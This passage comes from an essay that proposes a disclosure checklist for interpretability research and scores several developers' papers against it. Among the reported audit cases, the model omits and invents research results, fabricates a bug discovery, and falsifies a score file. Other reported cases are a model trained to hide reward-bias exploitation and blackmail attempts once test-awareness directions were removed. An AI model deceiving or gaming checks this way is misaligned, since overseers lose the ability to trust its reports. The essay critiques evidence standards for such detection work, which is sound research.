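| 5. Compute-equivalent downstream loss | 15% of Larch 2's training compute, from a curve fitted to six smaller models. The result is within their range. |
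| 6. Interpretability scores, with a null baseline | On a test where guessing scores 0.5, 60 latents scored below 0.6, 115 from 0.6 to 0.8, 175 from 0.8 to 0.9, and 150 at least 0.9. With a pass mark of 0.8, set in advance, 325 of 500 passed (65%; interval 61% to 69%). For a dictionary trained on a random copy of the model, 140 of 500 passed (28%; 24% to 32%). All the scores are available to download. |
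| 7. Sensitivity, with specificity and coverage | The latent was active on 252 of 400 apologies from a public labelled dataset (63%; 58% to 68%). Of 200 random activations, 150 involved an apology (75%; 69% to 80%). The dictionary has a latent for 84 of 120 concepts on a list fixed in advance (70%). |
| 8. Steering strength, hit rate and controls | At twice the latent's maximum, Larch 2 apologized on 116 of 200 new prompts (58%; 51% to 65%). It did so on 12 without steering, 18 with an equally large push in a random direction, and 190 when we simply told it to apologize. On 100 other prompts where it normally apologizes and the latent is active, switching the latent off removed 22 apologies. Switching off another equally active latent removed 4. |
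| 9. Circuit-tracing success rate | We publish no graphs. We tried 30 prompts and stopped after 3 explanations correctly predicted the effect of an intervention (10%; 3% to 26%). |
| 10. Runs and negative results | We trained 15 dictionaries: 3 for the main results, 1 repeat with a new seed, 1 for the null baseline, 6 that reconstructed activations poorly, and 4 that crashed. Of the 6 latents we steered, 4 had no clear effect and 1 produced nonsense. |
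| 11. Causal assumptions | We assume that "apology" is a single unit in the model. When we steered with the closest latent from the repeat dictionary, Larch 2 apologized on 98 of the same 200 prompts (49%). If the assumption is wrong, this direction still affects apologies, but it may combine several features. |
| 12. Omissions | We withhold the model's width and its absolute loss because competitors could use them to estimate our costs. We withhold users' chats for privacy, so we used public ones. We did not measure the effect of steering on general performance. |

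The prevalence claim holds for live latents, but readers now know that 28% of latents from a random model pass the same test, so they shouldn't take 65% as the share of latents that represent something Larch 2 learned. If they include dead latents, the pass rate falls to about 52%.

The causal claim is also weaker than the steering result alone suggests. Steering strongly with the latent made the model apologize much more often, but switching the latent off removed fewer than a quarter of the model's normal apologies. The latent probably contributes to those apologies but isn't their main cause. Telling the model to apologize also worked far better than steering, so the developer couldn't present steering as the best way to get apologies.

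### What it would cost

A team could reasonably object that paperwork takes time away from research. Many of the figures come from work it has to do anyway, such as checking a dictionary's reconstruction error, but the specificity and steering tests for Larch 2 would be extra work for many teams. Counting the tests with the repeat dictionary, they involve 1,400 short texts. If two people each spend half a minute judging each text, that takes about 23 hours in total.

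The null baseline would require extra computation, but a developer could reuse it, along with the figures in items 3 to 5, for every paper on the same dictionary.

A list can also save time. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers usually write their reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams contributing. With a clear list, they don't have to argue each time about what to include. It would help reviewers too. When Bai and colleagues had people check interpretability projects against a fixed checklist, each review took 2.2 hours on average, even though the reviewers also tried to reproduce the results.

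The time required would still be a greater burden for some than for others. A company with thousands of employees can easily spare 23 hours, but two students studying an open-weight model might struggle to. The full list is also less necessary for the students, because other people can test their model directly.

### Whether it is too early

Interpretability methods change quickly, and a standard could tie researchers to a poor method. MIAME had this problem when sequencing began to replace microarrays, and the new technology needed a separate standard. Items 3 to 6 in the table depend heavily on sparse dictionaries and could become obsolete in the same way. The items on claims, selection, failed attempts and omissions would apply to almost any method.

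Lan and colleagues reply that a growing field will be harder to organize later, and that early drafts at least reveal where people disagree. They also expect general approaches such as steering to last, even as the details change. They want guidelines to set only minimum requirements and to remain open to revision. A researcher who can't do a check should state the paper's conclusion more cautiously, but the paper doesn't have to be discarded.

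A disclosure list doesn't tell anyone which experiments to run, so a team with a completely new method could enter "not applicable" for half the table and describe its own checks instead. The list should carry a version number and a date, and someone has to be responsible for updating it. Organizations that look after standards can close, as the FGED Society did, although its website still hosts a description of MIAME.

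### How developers could game it

Developers could also learn to produce good entries without doing better research. They could lower the dead share by testing more tokens, or raise the interpretability score by choosing an easier test. The list makes this harder by requiring the number of tokens and a null baseline, but someone will find a trick it doesn't cover. For item 11, Lin and Liu recognize that authors might paste the same boilerplate every time, and want reviewers to look for real assumptions and tests.

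Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor". In one AI-written project that Bai and colleagues reviewed, the report claimed that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. The report could have included a completed table with the correct figure and still drawn the wrong conclusion. Bai and colleagues also noticed, though they didn't test it systematically, that their AI reviewer could find even more problems without a checklist. Reviewers should therefore read the paper and write down their own concerns before they turn to the table.

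Readers should also check each claim against the items it needs, rather than add up the entries and give each paper a score out of twelve. A total score would let a developer make up for hiding its steering controls by reporting L0, which is much easier. If an item that the claim needs is missing, readers should fall back on a weaker claim that the evidence supports, such as that a feature exists.

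False entries are a more serious problem, and only someone with access to the model can catch them. An outside reviewer wouldn't have to repeat everything. Suppose the reviewer picks three of the twelve entries at random after the paper comes out and checks them thoroughly. If $k$ entries are false, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - \binom{12-k}{3} \Big/ \binom{12}{3}$$

This gives 25% for one false entry and about 62% for three. A developer that expected several such checks a year would take a considerable risk by inventing figures. The journals that required MIAME could have run a similar check by trying to open the data for a few papers in each issue.

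## Score the developers' publications against the list

None of the publications scored below meets the whole list. OpenAI's 2024 paper on GPT-4 comes closest on reporting how much of the model a dictionary captures. Anthropic comes closest on steering, mainly because its July 2026 paper reports many of the hit rates and controls missing from the company's 2024 work.

### The scoring rules

An item counts as disclosed if readers can use it for its purpose on the list, even if a formal detail is missing. For example, Templeton and colleagues reported only that L0 was below 300, but this counts in full because it is enough to show that their dictionaries are sparse. They reported variance explained only as "at least 65%", which counts in part because it is too vague for comparing the three dictionaries.

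Appendices, linked data and interactive figures count as much as the main text. A plot without units gets partial credit. A result for a different model gets no credit, so OpenAI's tests of explanations on GPT-2 small don't count toward its score for GPT-4.

"Not applicable" means no claim in the publication needs the item. "Not found" means only that a search of the publication didn't turn it up. The number could still be in an image or a chart's hover text, or the developer may have measured it without publishing it.

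### The 2026 workspace paper

The newest work in the table is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The researchers claim that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that the models can put into words and use for reasoning, and that a much larger amount of processing doesn't depend on them. They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a few selected contents available to many specialized processes at once, and that we are conscious of those contents. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some on Opus 4.6.

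Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, doesn't need a sparse autoencoder. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream would affect the model's final activations, at the same token and at later ones. They then average the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \text{average over prompts, } t \text{ and } t' \ge t \text{ of } \frac{\partial\, \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial\, \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}$$

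Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual final step, $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, \mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

The output is a ranked list of the words that this activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one prompt. If a small change to the activation raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one prompt and lowers it by 3 in another, the two effects average to zero.

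Each direction comes with a word attached, so nobody has to write labels. That removes one opportunity for selective reporting, but someone still chooses which words in a readout to mention.

### How often the swaps worked

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It never mentions a spider, but "spider" appears in the readouts from the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6.

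A 2024 paper might have reported only this attractive example. Gurnee and colleagues also ran the test on 50 such prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the expected answer on 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If each prompt counts once, the 95% intervals are 40% to 67% for Haiku and 56% to 81% for the other two, so the test doesn't clearly show that the method works better on larger models.

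In another experiment, they checked whether one swap works for many different questions. Swapping France for China, for instance, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. An appendix shows the result of every trial:

| Kind of concept | Swaps that produced the expected answer |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Numbers | 0 of 48 |
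| All | 76 of 192 |

If the researchers had published only the country swaps, they could have truthfully reported a success rate of 88%. Across the full set, the rate was 40%, or 53% when they doubled the strength of the swap. They also found that swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, so readers know when to expect the method to work.

The paper also has good controls. On 90 prompts, the researchers built a representation of the unstated step (such as "spider") without using the lens, then split it into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected on 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder, even though the remainder held most of the variance. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering through the J-lens directions, the remainder's rate fell to 6%.

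They also tested an obvious alternative explanation, that the "spider" direction contains a little of "8", so swapping it changes the answer directly. If so, swapping "spider" and swapping "8" should work at the same depth. Swapping the unstated step took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses it to work out the answer.

### What the paper leaves uncounted

Gurnee and colleagues write that the readouts are usually interpretable in the middle layers, but that at some positions they couldn't make sense of the top words. They haven't measured how often this happens. Two people could easily measure it by reading the readouts at 100 randomly chosen positions, along with some from other prompts, and judging which ones fit the text.

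The lens can also identify only concepts whose names are a single token. In one test, "blackmail" appeared as "black", and readers had to guess the rest. On a separate set of prompts, the lens became much worse at finding unstated concepts as their names got longer. The researchers built two extensions to deal with this and describe the problems with both.

J-lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance in any layer. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the lens captures most of the model, and it warns that the lens might completely miss a well-practised harmful behaviour.

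An appendix includes an attribution graph for one arithmetic problem, made from J-lens directions. The researchers say that the graph is curated and that most of the influence on the answer passes through the part they can't name with the lens. They don't report how many other prompts they tried.

### What Anthropic released, and who commented

The team released code for computing the lens and the raw prompts for the experiments. Outsiders can use these on open-weight models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example that way. This helps confirm that the method works, but it can't confirm the 70% figure for Sonnet 4.5. The team also shows 50 randomly chosen replies from each of its two experiments on how the model describes its own experience, so readers can compare typical replies with the featured ones.

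Gurnee and colleagues don't mention releasing the matrices for Claude. Withholding them would be reasonable, since the number of rows in $J_\ell$ would reveal the dimension of the model's residual stream. They also number the layers from 0 to 100, which shows how deep each result occurs without revealing how many layers there are. This numbering is a good way to protect a trade secret, but they present it only as a convenience and don't list what they withheld.

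Outside comments are more visible than they were for Anthropic's earlier papers, where reviewers' remarks stayed private. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses that Anthropic invited from several experts. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired much of the research. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they write that Anthropic's paper was still changing, partly because of their questions, while they discussed it with one of its authors in May and June. They also put their discussion of later findings in italics, so readers can see some of what changed.

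Anthropic still chose the commentators. Their expertise is in the interpretation of the results, and publishing their views doesn't verify the figures behind them.

### The scorecard

The Haiku column combines the two circuit-tracing papers.

| Item | Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | GPT-4 (2024) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim type | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
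| 2. Sampling frame and selection rule | Partly: some search rules, few totals | Partly: random button, but no reason for the selected features | Partly: says that examples are successes | Partly: fixed prompt sets, but no rule for the audit cases |
| 3. Dictionary size, dead share and L0 | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly: dead share not found | Not applicable |
| 4. Variance explained, by layer | Partly: a lower bound | Partly: a formula | Partly: one overall figure | Disclosed |
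| 5. Compute-equivalent downstream loss | Not found | Disclosed | Not found | Not applicable |
| 6. Interpretability scores, with a null baseline | Partly: no null baseline | Not found | Partly: no null baseline | Partly: compared with other lenses only |
| 7. Sensitivity, with specificity and coverage | Partly: little on sensitivity | Partly: coverage only | Not found | Partly: tested on known concepts |
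| 8. Steering strength, hit rate and controls | Partly: no hit rates | Not applicable | Partly: no overall hit rate | Disclosed |
| 9. Circuit-tracing success rate | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partly: number of prompts missing | Not found |
| 10. Runs and negative results | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 11. Causal assumptions | Partly | Not applicable | Partly | Partly |
| 12. Omissions | Partly: one reason for several items | Partly: limits of the viewer | Partly: explains one missing score | Not found |

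Five of the 48 entries are "disclosed" and 31 are "partly". Partial scores are common because these researchers usually mention a problem, often frankly, but leave out the number needed to judge how serious it is.

Item 10 is typical. Templeton and colleagues say they tried a range of learning rates and kept the one with the lowest loss, but they don't say how many dictionaries they trained. Gurnee and colleagues compare several versions of the lens and report no meaningful improvement from restricting the text they averaged over. This is more informative than the 2024 account, but it covers only one part of the project. None of the four columns includes a log of attempts.

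Some entries could reasonably change. For example, item 3 is scored "not applicable" because the J-lens has no trained dictionary, but the 2026 paper also uses sparse autoencoders in side experiments. It gives the size of one, about a million latents, but its share of dead latents, L0 and reconstruction error are all "not found". A strict scorer would therefore change the entry to "partly".

The 2026 paper's score on item 8 is also generous, because one of the paper's most alarming experiments lacks the controls that most of its other experiments have.

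### Why system cards matter most

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. If a system card overstates how well a method detects deception, the company may release a model it should have held back, and outsiders may accept the decision. A research paper that overstates how well the same method explains rhyming does little harm.

The scorecard covers research papers, not system cards, so it doesn't rank developers on the evidence behind their releases. But Gurnee and colleagues discuss several cases from Anthropic's audits of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and these show what a reader of a system card would need to know.

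In a case that also appears in the Opus 4.5 system card, an automated auditor told Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about. The model looked up interpretability research, and the auditor returned fake results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention these results and instead described invented research progress. At a position inside the fake results, the J-lens readout included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The researchers conclude that the model had recognized an attempt to manipulate it, "which led it to omit mention of the results entirely".

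The case shows that words related to fakery were prominent in the readout before the model replied, which is useful because the reply gave no hint of it. It doesn't establish that recognizing the trick caused the omission, since the researchers don't describe removing those directions to see whether the model would then mention the results. It also doesn't show how often the lens detects this kind of recognition, or how often "fake" appears when the search results are real.

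The four Opus 4.6 cases come from Anthropic's audit of the model before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the plan changed, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything about deception. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false numbers.

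Readers would need the same counts for honest transcripts. Suppose that 10% of transcripts involve some kind of fabrication, and that "fake" appears in the readouts for 80% of those. If it also appears in 40% of honest transcripts, the chance that a flagged transcript involves fabrication is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.4} \approx 18\%$$

If it appears in only 4% of honest ones, the chance is about 69%. The four cases fit either figure. Gurnee and colleagues don't say how many audit transcripts they read to find them.

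The evidence is better for models that researchers trained to misbehave. One such model had learned to exploit biases in the systems that scored its answers and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem, but never in those of a comparison model without the hidden objective. However, the researchers already knew what to look for, as in the circuit-tracing study of a hidden goal.

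### The blackmail experiment

In one audit scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. This result is important, but the evidence for it has a gap because in 71% of the runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

The researchers then removed 28 directions for words and fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%, with an interval of about 4% to 12%). The interval treats the runs as independent, but they came from only six prompts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

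This result would matter in a system card. Zero attempts out of 180 is much less reassuring if the model behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested. The researchers point out that the model still refused in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds.

But they don't describe a control in which they removed 28 unrelated directions. Removing so much from the model's activations might make its behaviour more erratic, whatever the directions represent. They also chose the 28 from words that appeared in readouts for the same six prompts. The large fall in remarks about testing makes their explanation plausible, but a random control and new prompts would make the case much stronger.

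Another experiment in the paper shows how a control can change the interpretation of a result. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles, which lowered its score on a deception test from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing ethics-related directions raised the score to 0.23, reversing more than half of the improvement. But the same removal also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the effect probably had nothing to do with the training.

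### What a detection score leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to build a simple score for whether a model thinks it is being tested. They used about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6, 198 of which another interpretability tool had flagged. On a subset containing all 198 flagged positions and 594 others, the score had an AUROC of 0.853 (guessing gives 0.5).

An auditor would need to pick a threshold. With an AUROC of 0.853, one plausible threshold would catch two-thirds of the flagged positions and wrongly pick out 15% of the others. Over all 94,000 positions, that is about 130 correct alarms and 14,000 false ones. Readers couldn't work this out from a system card that gave only the AUROC.

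The other tool's flags for what the model recognized also aren't known to be correct, so the AUROC measures how well the two tools agree. To their credit, the researchers acknowledge this problem in a related experiment and publish some unfavorable results. They compared 16 sets of evaluation transcripts with ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website, and six of the sets scored no higher than the conversations. When they gave the lens to an automated auditor, the lens did about as well as the other tool on four of six cases but much worse on the remaining two.

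For each internal finding that supports a release, a system card should therefore give the number of transcripts examined, the number that showed the signal, the number of ordinary transcripts that showed it, and the detection rate on models with known problems. These four numbers would fit in one row of a table.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a well-known scorecard for AI developers, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators and ranks IBM first. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 but up from 37 in 2023. Stanford University (2025) gives the same average for 2024 but reports 40 for 2025.

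The fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. The 2025 edition changed its indicators, made several of them harder to meet, and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. Scores on an interpretability scorecard would also be hard to compare whenever the list changed. Its publisher should print the version of the list next to each score and, for at least one year, score the same publications under both the old and new versions.

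The index is also a good model for letting developers respond. Before publishing the first edition in 2023, its researchers let companies see and contest their draft scores. This step would be especially useful for "not found" entries, which a developer can often correct by pointing to a page. To keep the process fair, scorers could give developers two weeks to reply, print each reply beside the score, and change an entry only when the evidence is public. If a developer responds by publishing a missing figure, scorers should credit it and note the new date.

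The abstract of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the new indicators cover data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and doesn't mention interpretability. One of the 100 indicators could still be relevant, but an index this broad isn't designed to cover dead latents or steering controls. A company could score well on it and still publish interpretability claims that nobody can judge.

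### Whether the scorecard is fair

A developer that publishes more exposes more gaps. Gurnee and colleagues got "not found" on item 9 because they included one experimental attribution graph in an appendix. If they had left it out, the entry would be "not applicable" and the column would look better, but they should not get credit for withholding the graph.

One remedy is to score the central claims separately. The graph is a side demonstration, so the missing success rate matters little. Circuit tracing is the main method in the Haiku papers, so the missing number of prompts is a serious gap, even though the table gives them the better score on this item.

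Developers that publish nothing about their closed models do not appear in the table. Google DeepMind has no column because its study of negative results used an open-weight model, and filling a column with "not found" would wrongly suggest that it had made claims without supporting them. But being left out isn't a good score either, so a regular scorecard should name the developers for which it found nothing to score in a separate list beside the table.

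Choosing which publications to score is also a form of selection. Three of the four columns are about Anthropic's models, but none covers the company's introspection paper, which reports hit rates and false alarms. A regular scorecard could avoid this by including all of a given year's interpretability publications on closed models.

### Whether disclosure has improved since 2024

Disclosure has improved for experiments that change a model's activations, at least at Anthropic. In 2024, it published striking examples of steering without reporting how often steering worked. The introspection paper of 2025 and the workspace paper of 2026 both report how often the effect occurred and what happened under several controls. Anthropic also now publishes some outside responses, whereas earlier comments on its drafts stayed private.

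Reporting on dictionaries has not improved similarly. OpenAI's compute-equivalent loss from 2024 is still the only one in the table, and Anthropic's 2025 papers didn't give one for Haiku. This may be partly because researchers have moved to other methods, but Anthropic still used sparse autoencoders in its 2026 side experiments and published less about their quality than it did in 2024. The 2024 paper also included a short statement about what Anthropic withheld, but no equivalent turned up in the 2026 paper.

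The table can't show a trend for OpenAI, which has only one column, or for Google DeepMind. Stanford University concluded from the 2025 index that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it, not on industry-wide incentives. If that also holds for interpretability, Anthropic's better reporting of steering experiments may not spread to other developers unless journals, regulators or customers start asking for it.
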